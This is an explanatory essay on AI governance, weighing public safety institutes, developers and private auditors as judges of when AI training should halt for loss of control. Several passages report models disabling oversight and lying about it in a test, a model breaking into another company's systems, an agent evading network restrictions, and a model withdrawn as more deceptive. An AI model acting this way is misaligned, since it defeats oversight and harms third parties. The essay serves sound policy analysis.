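# Who should judge how close an AI system is to loss of control: public AI safety institutes and their rivals

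## What has to be judged, and what public institutes do now

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies how they could cause serious harm. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023, and other governments have since set up their own. One proposal would require companies developing the most advanced systems to stop training any system that comes too close to escaping human control. Someone would have to judge when a system is too close, and the public institutes are an obvious candidate because they already test these models and no AI company owns them. Others would leave that judgement to the developers or to private organisations that check developers' work, and some would rather not make a halt depend on anyone's judgement.

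Whoever gets the job will have to decide what counts as loss of control and what counts as close. Neither has a settled meaning.

### Loss of control, misuse and malfunction

Loss of control here means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop it. Official definitions roughly agree on this but differ on how severe the situation must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides companies in following the EU's AI Act, covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a much stricter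 definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. If a company's AI agent ignored its stop command for an afternoon, until an engineer cut off the servers, the incident would arguably fall under the European wording but well short of the report's definition.

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), reviewed definitions from AI, aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity and found no common one to adopt. The Playbook therefore grades cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A "deviation" is low on both. "Bounded" loss of control is severe, but people can still end it. "Strict" loss of control is both severe and persistent. A rule that halts training is meant to prevent the strict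 kind, so it would presumably have to rely on evidence from milder cases.

Loss of control can also happen slowly. Bengio and colleagues separate active loss of control, in which a system's behaviour undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that their supervision becomes a formality. The passive version may be just as serious, but testing one model in a laboratory would reveal little about it, and halting one training run would do little to prevent it. The dispute over who should judge is about the active version.

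Misuse differs from loss of control in that the system does what its user wants and the danger comes from the user, as when someone gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. Loss of control can happen without anyone wanting it. The two can overlap, since somebody could deliberately build or instruct a system to escape oversight, a possibility that Bengio and colleagues take seriously. Some abilities also matter for both. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that persuasion and self-copying are relevant to misuse too, so testing for either helps assess both risks.

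Loss of control also differs from ordinary malfunction, such as when a chatbot invents a court case or an agent books the wrong flight. Nobody intended these errors, but the user can notice them and the developer can retrain the model without the system resisting. Loss of control would require a system to have much greater abilities and use them against the people and tools that oversee it.

Uuk and colleagues distinguish misalignment from loss of control. A system is misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but a misaligned one might too, if the safety measures around it are strong enough. A judge who finds misalignment therefore still has to examine those safety measures before concluding that control has been lost.

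### What "close" could mean

Bengio and colleagues say a loss of control would require three things: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people have deployed it where it has the opportunity to do so. Each suggests a different meaning of "close" to loss of control.

On the first reading, a system is close to loss of control when it has the abilities that loss of control would require. The list in the International Report includes long-range planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight, making and maintaining copies of itself, and situational awareness, which is the capacity to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. These abilities are defined by observable behavior, regardless of whether the system is conscious. Experts disagree about which combination of them would be enough, and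 at what level. In this sense, each generation of models can be closer to loss of control than the last, even if nothing has ever gone wrong.

A system could also count as close to loss of control because it is inclined to act against oversight. Evidence of inclination is hard to interpret. In one laboratory experiment described in the International Report, researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This is good evidence that the models could do it, but weaker evidence that they would do it unprompted, because the instruction came close to asking for it.

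On the remaining reading, closeness depends on the system's surroundings. A system is close when its safeguards are failing, or when it has so much access that a small failure would be enough. Bengio and colleagues divide the surroundings into how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI system can act through, and what it has permission to do. A model that can rent cloud servers and run its own code has opportunities to escape control that the same model lacks when answering customer complaints. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades this sort of deterioration on a warning scale, where level 5 is a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms" that corrective measures no longer fix. Control has already been lost by then, so a halt meant to prevent the loss has to come at a lower level.

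These readings can give opposite answers about one system. A model that copies itself competently in tests, but has never resisted an instruction and runs in a tightly sealed environment, is close to loss of control by ability and far from it by the other two measures. A halt based on ability alone will sometimes stop systems that would have caused no trouble. Waiting until safeguards are failing may leave it too late for a halt to work, and laboratory results cannot settle which error is worse.

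### Tests and thresholds

Of the three, institutes have the most practice in testing ability. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, regardless of whether it would. Testers usually cannot stage the harmful act, so they break it into steps and set tasks for each. The UK institute did this for self-copying in 2025. The two then-current models it tested did well on tasks such as obtaining computing power and had mixed results on others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test of hacking, in which evaluators record how far a model gets through a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network.

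A low score means little unless the testers have tried hard to get a high one, an effort called elicitation. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*, the UK institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions on the public versions of models before setting them complex tasks. They also run tests that leave the restrictions in place and try to break them. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four experts who asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, got a refusal, and then sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. This shows that the refusals can be broken, but it isn't evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

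Test results lead to action only if someone has set a threshold, a level at which a stated action is required. There are currently three kinds of threshold.

A capability threshold sets a level of measured ability. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for hacking, which a model reaches if, among other things, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

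A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm that people will accept. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking is of this type, since it depends on "additional expected harm at severe scale". To turn such a phrase into a number, Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected harm for each route of attack:

expected harm = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. With 1,000 attempts a year and $2 million of damage per success, a model that lifts the success rate from 1% to 3% adds $40 million to the expected annual harm, raising it from $20 million to $60 million. A regulator that had set the limit at $30 million would have to act.

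A compute threshold is a limit defined by the amount of calculation used to train a model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), and a US executive order, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold brought extra obligations but did not require developers to stop. Compute is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet, but it is only a proxy for what the model will be able to do.

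The three kinds can give different results for the same model. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could pass OpenAI's "High" capability level for hacking without triggering Google DeepMind's harm-based threshold. Expected harm also depends on who gets the model, so they multiply it by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for open access through a public interface and lower for restricted access. It can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it up, which anyone can then copy and alter). This calculation makes sense for misuse but is hard to apply to a decision to halt training, because a half-trained model has no users. For AI that automates AI research, which they connect with loss of control, they drop expected harm and propose watching for a break in the trend of AI progress.

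At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments set themselves the goal of defining the point at which risks from advanced AI become severe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds had resulted.

### Stopping training and blocking release

Here, a halt means stopping a training run or not starting the next one, while blocking release means keeping a finished model inside the company. The two guard against different dangers. Blocking release protects the public from harm by the model's users, but it protects no one from the model itself while the developer's staff keep running it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* mentions a series of cases in which advanced models hacked outside organisations during testing.

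The research organisation METR compared twelve published company safety policies. By the count that Anterola and colleagues cite, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

Public testing focuses much more on release. The UK institute gets access to models before deployment under voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported in October 2026. Its US counterpart announced agreements in 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before and after deployment and some joint research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bad result on a finished model can delay its launch or count as an argument against the next training run, but it comes too late to stop the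 run that produced the model. To judge whether a run should be halted, an institute would need to see models during training.

US agencies took one step in that direction in October 2026, when they issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover AI agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that containment holds before the agents resume work, and notify the government. The guidance applies after something has gone wrong, and it leaves the decision to stop with the developer.

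### The institutes

The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI, and the government launched it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States announced its own at the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

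The word "safety" then began to disappear from these bodies' names. In February 2025 the British body became the AI Security Institute (AISI). DSIT, the science department that then housed it, announced the change in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The announcement listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of the institute's focus, though the minister also promised that its work would not change. In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary said that innovators would "no longer be limited" by its standards, as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation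 and Science, which the UK institute coordinates. In October 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump had told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

The UK institute tests models and gives advice, but does not approve or ban them. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) says that the institute is "not a regulator", would not aim to designate any system as safe, and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". Its findings go to the developers, who decide what to do about them. The same document made loss of control one of four areas for early testing. It listed the abilities to deceive human operators, replicate autonomously and adapt to human attempts to intervene, and added that the institute might track how far AI systems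 can help to build more powerful ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute is most safely described as part of the Cabinet Office, though accounts differ. *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on its July 2026 reorganisation, moves responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, and the institute's official page still described it as part of that department in November 2026. Older accounts place it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose functions the government divided among other departments in the reorganisation. Some newer ones place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which was created at the same time to bring together the prime minister's office and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve it.

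CAISSI remains within NIST and, as of November 2026, had no permanent head. It too works through voluntary agreements. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its remit is to be industry's main point of contact in the US government and to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The remit does not mention loss of control, although CAISSI developed the October guidance on agents that undermine their operators' controls. The remit also includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is an odd duty for a body that might one day have to recommend a halt. A typical recent product is a misuse test of 600 chemistry questions, developed with the company Scale AI. As FedScoop's *Scale publishes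 first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains, the questions measure how much a model helps a human user with work that could serve good or bad ends.

The EU AI Office, created in 2024 as part of the European Commission's technology department, takes part in the international network alongside the institutes, but it is also a regulator. Under the AI Act it can demand information from developers that sell general-purpose models in Europe, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. The Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to assess loss of control as one of four systemic risks.

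## The case for public institutes as the judge

Neither the British nor the American institute currently decides whether a training run should stop. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give the institutes that power. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, proposed the treaty in TIME in November 2024. Four months later, he and two co-authors developed it in more detail.

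### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Under the original version, signatory countries, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI gets too close to loss of control. Barten leaves it to the AI safety institutes to define "too close", citing their testing experience and public ownership. He admits the question will remain difficult, but someone has to answer it.

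Work on AI for a single task, such as climate modelling, could continue as before. Developers could also keep building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was low enough. Barten gives the example of 0.002% a year, which he describes as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turn the idea into a procedure:

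1. The institutes set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. Models below it escape the treaty's tests.
2. Above the threshold, institutes or other public bodies test each model during its development, with at least partial access to its internals. The institutes approve the intervals between tests. They may also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a stated level.
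3. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, governments make sure that its development pauses. The risk can come from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse.

In the 2025 version, a judgement about one model stops only that model, whereas in the 2024 article one judgement about the state of AI would stop all potentially unsafe training in the signatory countries. Judging a single model is easier and acting on the judgement is less drastic, but the institutes would have to make a new judgement for every large model.

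The plan is unclear about whether a developer must pause when the tests are inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests that a developer who can't convince them has to stop. But they then write that the pause follows if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that the developer can carry on until then. The difference matters because inconclusive results would probably be common, given that the paper itself calls evaluation an immature science.

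The paper is also a little unclear about who would impose a pause. Its abstract gives the network of institutes the authority to pause development, but its list of provisions makes governments responsible for enforcement. The natural reading is that the institutes make the judgment and governments act on it.

The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, with no exception for an international research laboratory. Institutes would probably have to accept each other's results, because each may get deep access only to models from its own country. This arrangement would depend heavily on the American and Chinese institutes. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, but five organisations together did similar work.

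### The argument in six premises

The argument for giving this job to public institutes has six premises, drawn from the treaty, the British government and research on auditing.

| | Premise | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conditional halt needs a judge. | The case against making a halt depend on any evaluator's verdict |
| 2 | The judge needs skill in evaluating AI models. | Can closeness to loss of control be measured?; Do public institutes have the skill, access and security? |
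| 3 | The judge must not profit from a favourable answer. | Are public institutes independent of companies and of politicians? |
| 4 | The judge must be able to handle secret information. | Do public institutes have the skill, access and security? |
| 5 | The judge should answer to the public. | Who should set the threshold? |
| 6 | Public institutes fit this description best. | The case for developers and for private verifiers; What design would make the judgement credible? |

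Even if all six hold, a verdict stops nothing unless somebody can enforce it, which is the subject of "Who could enforce a halt?".

A conditional halt to AI development needs someone to judge when serious threats are too close. An unconditional pause on training wouldn't, but in TIME, Barten sets that option aside because many people find it politically unpalatable while dangerous AI may still be far off. He also thinks that one breakthrough could bring dangerous AI within a few months' training, so the rules have to exist beforehand. A conditional halt is meant to deal with both worries. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that it would limit development only when the threats get too close, so nobody has to predict the date. A fixed compute limit could also work without a judge, but the treaty uses compute only to pick out the models worth testing.

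**The judge needs evaluation skill, and the institutes have some.** The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that such testing found safety problems that developers fixed before release. But finding faults is easier than ruling on whether a model is safe enough to go on training. The UK AI Safety Institute says in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that its tests are preliminary and are not a comprehensive assessment of a system's safety. It describes itself as a "secondary check" and does not warrant that its feedback to developers is accurate. An institute could hardly keep that disclaimer if its verdict could stop a large training run.

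**The judge must not profit from a favourable answer.** When Sunak (2023) announced the British institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, he said that only the organisations developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". Companies could pay someone else to test their systems, and the best evidence on how well that kind of arrangement works comes from factories in India.

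In the state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and sent a second team, unannounced, to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to their accuracy.

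At plants still under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's reports under the two sets. The false reports therefore resulted more from the rules than from the individual auditors.

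This is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own judge, at least where checks on the judge are weak. But the more honest auditors in Gujarat were also private firms, so it isn't evidence that the judge has to be a government body. The researchers also changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each change contributed.

**The judge must be able to handle secrets.** The UK government argues that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The argument is stronger for weapons tests than for loss-of-control tests. Testing whether a model can help with a nerve agent may well require knowledge that a state would rather not share, but testing whether it can copy itself to another server mostly doesn't.

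For loss of control, the important secrets are the developers' model weights, training methods and records of runs in progress. Competitors would like to see all of these, and competition law can limit what developers tell each other. The UK government suggests that its institute could act as a trusted intermediary. Such a body could compare unreleased models from several companies without any company seeing another's. The tests also need protection, and the UK AI Safety Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the results.

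**The judge should answer to the public.** A halt would harm people who had no say in it, and so would a disaster that a halt could have prevented. Sunak argued that only nation states have "the power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe. He was defending an institute that could not stop anything, and he said in the same speech that Britain would not rush to regulate. But his argument applies more strongly to a body that could trigger a halt.

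Secrecy makes a public institute less accountable. If an institute calls for a halt based on evidence it can't publish, the public has to trust the institute, much as it now has to trust developers. Someone with access to the evidence, perhaps a parliamentary committee, would have to check the verdict on the public's behalf.

### Who audits in nine other industries

Supporting the remaining premise, that public institutes fit best, requires comparing them with the alternatives. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks for evidence outside AI by comparing nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one European. These cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, financial securities and large online platforms, plus the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

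They divide any audit into three jobs: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies turned out to do more of this work where an audit has high "criticality", which has four components:

- **Risk uncertainty**, or how poorly people understand the risks. The study estimates this from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still under development.
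- **Potential harm to third parties**, for which it mainly uses the UK's National Risk Register.
- **Verification costs**, meaning how hard it is to check a company's claims. A simulation counts as cheap and an experiment in real conditions as expensive.
- **Information sensitivity**, which it measures by how strictly governments restrict the information that auditors need.

Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominate the market, since there are fewer audits to carry out. In nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, they take part in all three jobs. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, while the government oversees the auditors.

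Stein and colleagues derive a three-step method from this pattern for deciding who should audit what. The first step is to ask how critical the audit is. If it is very critical, independence matters most. The second is to ask who has, or could build, the staff, skill and access to do it efficiently. This step favours private firms when criticality is low and there are many audits to do. The third is to choose the kind of auditor whose strengths match those answers.

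An AI developer might face two very different audits. One checks whether the company has a proper emergency procedure. Auditors in other industries routinely do this, and little harm would follow if the findings leaked. The other uses access to an unreleased model's internals to try to get the model to copy itself. This work has no standard method and few people have the skills for it. The findings could be dangerous if misused, and a mistake could hurt people who have nothing to do with the company.

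Under the method, the emergency procedure goes to a private auditor and the self-copying test to a public body. More generally, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in model tests that involve critical risks, require access to internals and expose sensitive information. Private firms, under public oversight, would handle most audits of governance and security, along with standard benchmarks that need only a model's answers. Few developers build advanced AI, and training the best models is expensive, so even a fairly slow public body might keep up with the volume of work. Scholefield and colleagues divide the work in much the same way in their treaty.

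The Gujarat experiment suggests that collecting the evidence for a halt matters as much as judging it. The regulator there was a public body, but it couldn't rely on the audits because private auditors gave it false readings. An institute that ruled only on test results supplied by the developer would have the same weakness. Stein and colleagues expect developers to help collect evidence in every kind of audit, so an institute would need enough access to repeat the important tests itself.

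### How many people it would take

Testing models directly takes far more staff than supervising other people's tests. To estimate how many, Stein and colleagues counted the auditing staff at US regulators and scaled the numbers to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024:

staff for AI = (regulator's auditing staff ÷ industry revenue) × AI industry revenue

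The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, had about 1,820 people on this work for an industry with about $63 billion in revenue. That is 29 people per billion dollars, and the same ratio would mean roughly 720 people for AI. Using the other regulators' ratios leads to very different numbers.

| Industry | Auditing staff at the US regulator | Scaled to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
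| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues conclude that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of auditing staff if AI stays as critical and as concentrated as the industries that public bodies audit directly. Most would probably have to be technical specialists, as they are at aviation and medical device regulators.

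The method is crude, as they acknowledge. The nuclear figure comes from scaling up about 40 people in a market worth well under a billion dollars. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much auditing is needed. If AI companies doubled their revenue but trained the same number of models, the formula would double the number of auditors for no obvious reason.

They also asked specialists to estimate the work directly, and 11 people from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits replied. The tests most relevant to loss of control are those for self-copying and deception with full access to the model. Within one to three years, if the risks proved critical, these tests would take 10 to 100 people a month of work per model, and judging the results of all the model tests would take another 3 to 20 people. Reviewing a company's risk-management system would take one or two people a few weeks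 at most. The range for the tests is wide, but it suggests the treaty would require a lot of staff time, since testing at intervals during training would mean repeating much of this work for every large model.

### From who does audit to who should

Stein and colleagues compare who audits in each industry, but they acknowledge that they did not measure which arrangement works. They assume that an audit regime will work well if the auditor's strengths suit the conditions of the industry. Arguing that governments should check AI because they check the most dangerous industries therefore requires some confidence that those industries' arrangements are good ones, even though politics and historical accident helped shape them.

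Public bodies are more involved in aviation than in any of the other regimes except nuclear cybersecurity, yet Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification and deference to the company. The disasters arguably strengthen the case for public testing, since the danger came from leaving too much of the checking to the manufacturer. But they also show that a company can do much of the judging even in a formally public system.

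AI's place in the comparison is uncertain too. Stein and colleagues average all their factors, including market concentration and public attention, on a scale from 1 to 3. Accounting scores 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66. Advanced AI could score from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on assumptions about its risks and its market. The highest score would put it above every industry in the study, while the lowest would put it below the cybersecurity of power grids, where third parties do much of the auditing. Someone who accepts the method but dismisses loss of control as fiction could therefore still leave the testing to private firms.

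The method also allows auditors other than government institutes. Even the most critical audits can be done by private specialists whom a public body appoints, which is close to what worked in Gujarat. And the need for direct public testing may be temporary. In aviation, medical devices and several of the other industries, public bodies learned enough from their access to standardise the tests, and private auditors gradually took over some of the work.

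Robert Trager, one of Stein's co-authors, also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Brundage and many colleagues, which favours a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". The paper notes that its authors don't all endorse every claim in it, so Trager may not have changed his mind. Both papers call for governments to set the rules and supervise private auditors, but they differ on whether a government body should carry out the most sensitive tests itself.

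## The case for developers and for private verifiers

The case for leaving the judgement with developers is that they know far more about their training runs than any outsider does. But halting a run costs the developer money and may let a rival take the lead, so people understandably want someone else to decide. Private verifiers might be able to acquire much of the developer's knowledge without having the same financial interest.

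### What developers can see and do

Institutes mostly get a model when it is nearly finished, whereas its developer can test it from the start of training. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that companies increasingly run their own safety tests throughout development, partly to fix weaknesses before launch.

Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI describes its monitoring of training runs in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects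 them to pause the activity. The monitoring takes about a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. An institute that tests a model every few months could not respond this quickly.

Developers also bear some of the liability. A model that escapes control could damage its maker's own systems, bring lawsuits and drive away customers. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published safety framework, although the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Liability is a weaker argument for the worst cases. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more.

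The best evidence for the developers is that they have paused training and withheld a model. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. In the autumn it paused training on its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A week later it canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to act without permission, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently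 Aligned* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks.

The companies made these expensive decisions themselves. But being closest to the system did not ensure that OpenAI was watching the right part of it. Its first pause came after a model had already broken out of its test environment, and the company admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools.

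### What the companies' frameworks require

A safety framework is a company's published plan for what it will do as its models become more dangerous. METR, which also tests AI models, proposed the idea behind most of them in 2023. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, by METR's policy director, Painter (2025), explains how it works. A company names a capability that it could not yet handle safely and the protections it would need. If a model is about to reach that capability before the protections are ready, the company halts development until they are. People who think dangerous AI is decades away can accept such a rule, because if they are right the company never has to stop.

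The original proposal had an escape clause that let a company carry on if it believed that the danger from AI was already intolerable and that its own inaction would make things worse. The company would then have to notify the authorities, argue for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was real.

The newer frameworks emphasize AI that automates AI research because, as Painter explains, if a system can improve AI, it becomes very hard to be confident about what its successors won't be able to do.

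Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks AI self-improvement partly because it could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems". A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard.

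That is the clearest halt clause of the three, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that both indicators come too late. At four weeks per generation, OpenAI could go through about three generations of models in three months before the second indicator applied. Read literally, the word "specified" would also let development resume once the safeguards existed on paper. The essay proposes requiring a halt once a model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body.

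Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), at version 3.4 since July 2026, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a doubling in the speed of AI progress, so that two years' progress happens in one, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration likely. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, doubling the speed would raise their combined yearly gain from 9 times (3 × 3) to 81 times (9 × 9).

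Crossing this threshold doesn't in itself oblige Anthropic to stop. The company promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
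- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match their precautions.

A close race in which one rival is careless or secretive fits neither description. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but doesn't promise to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If their reason for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the decision.

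Google DeepMind's rules are looser on this point. Its previous *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, called its warning levels for misalignment exploratory and attached no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) merges misalignment with automated AI research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement. The firmest duty in the summary by ConductAtlas is to get internal approval before broadly releasing a model with critical capabilities. The company also makes a qualified pledge to tell governments about a model that poses a material risk to public safety, but neither commitment would stop a training run.

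*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%, so the youth of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

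Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" about pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. None scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company might behave better or worse than its score suggests. The top score went to a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

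### When the company can change the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with the conditional promises above. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused, the companies with the weakest protections could set the pace, and the careful developer could lose its ability to do safety research. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author pushed for the change, adds that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

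The argument that rivals won't stop is a serious one against halting alone, but a poor one for letting each company judge itself, because the solution to that problem is a rule that binds them all. Anthropic more or less agrees, concluding in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers and decide which of their safety arguments are adequate.

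OpenAI's experience shows how much discretion a company has even when its rule stays the same. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the company's models might already have passed its Critical threshold for hacking, which has the same halt clause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its upcoming Astra model.

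OpenAI then stopped much of the work on Astra, but continued training and tests that met the new security requirements. It also said it would revise the framework, and by October it had released GPT-6 Astra. The new safeguards may well have been good enough, in which case the clause had worked as intended. But OpenAI had decided for itself when the threshold was near, how much work had to stop and when it could resume.

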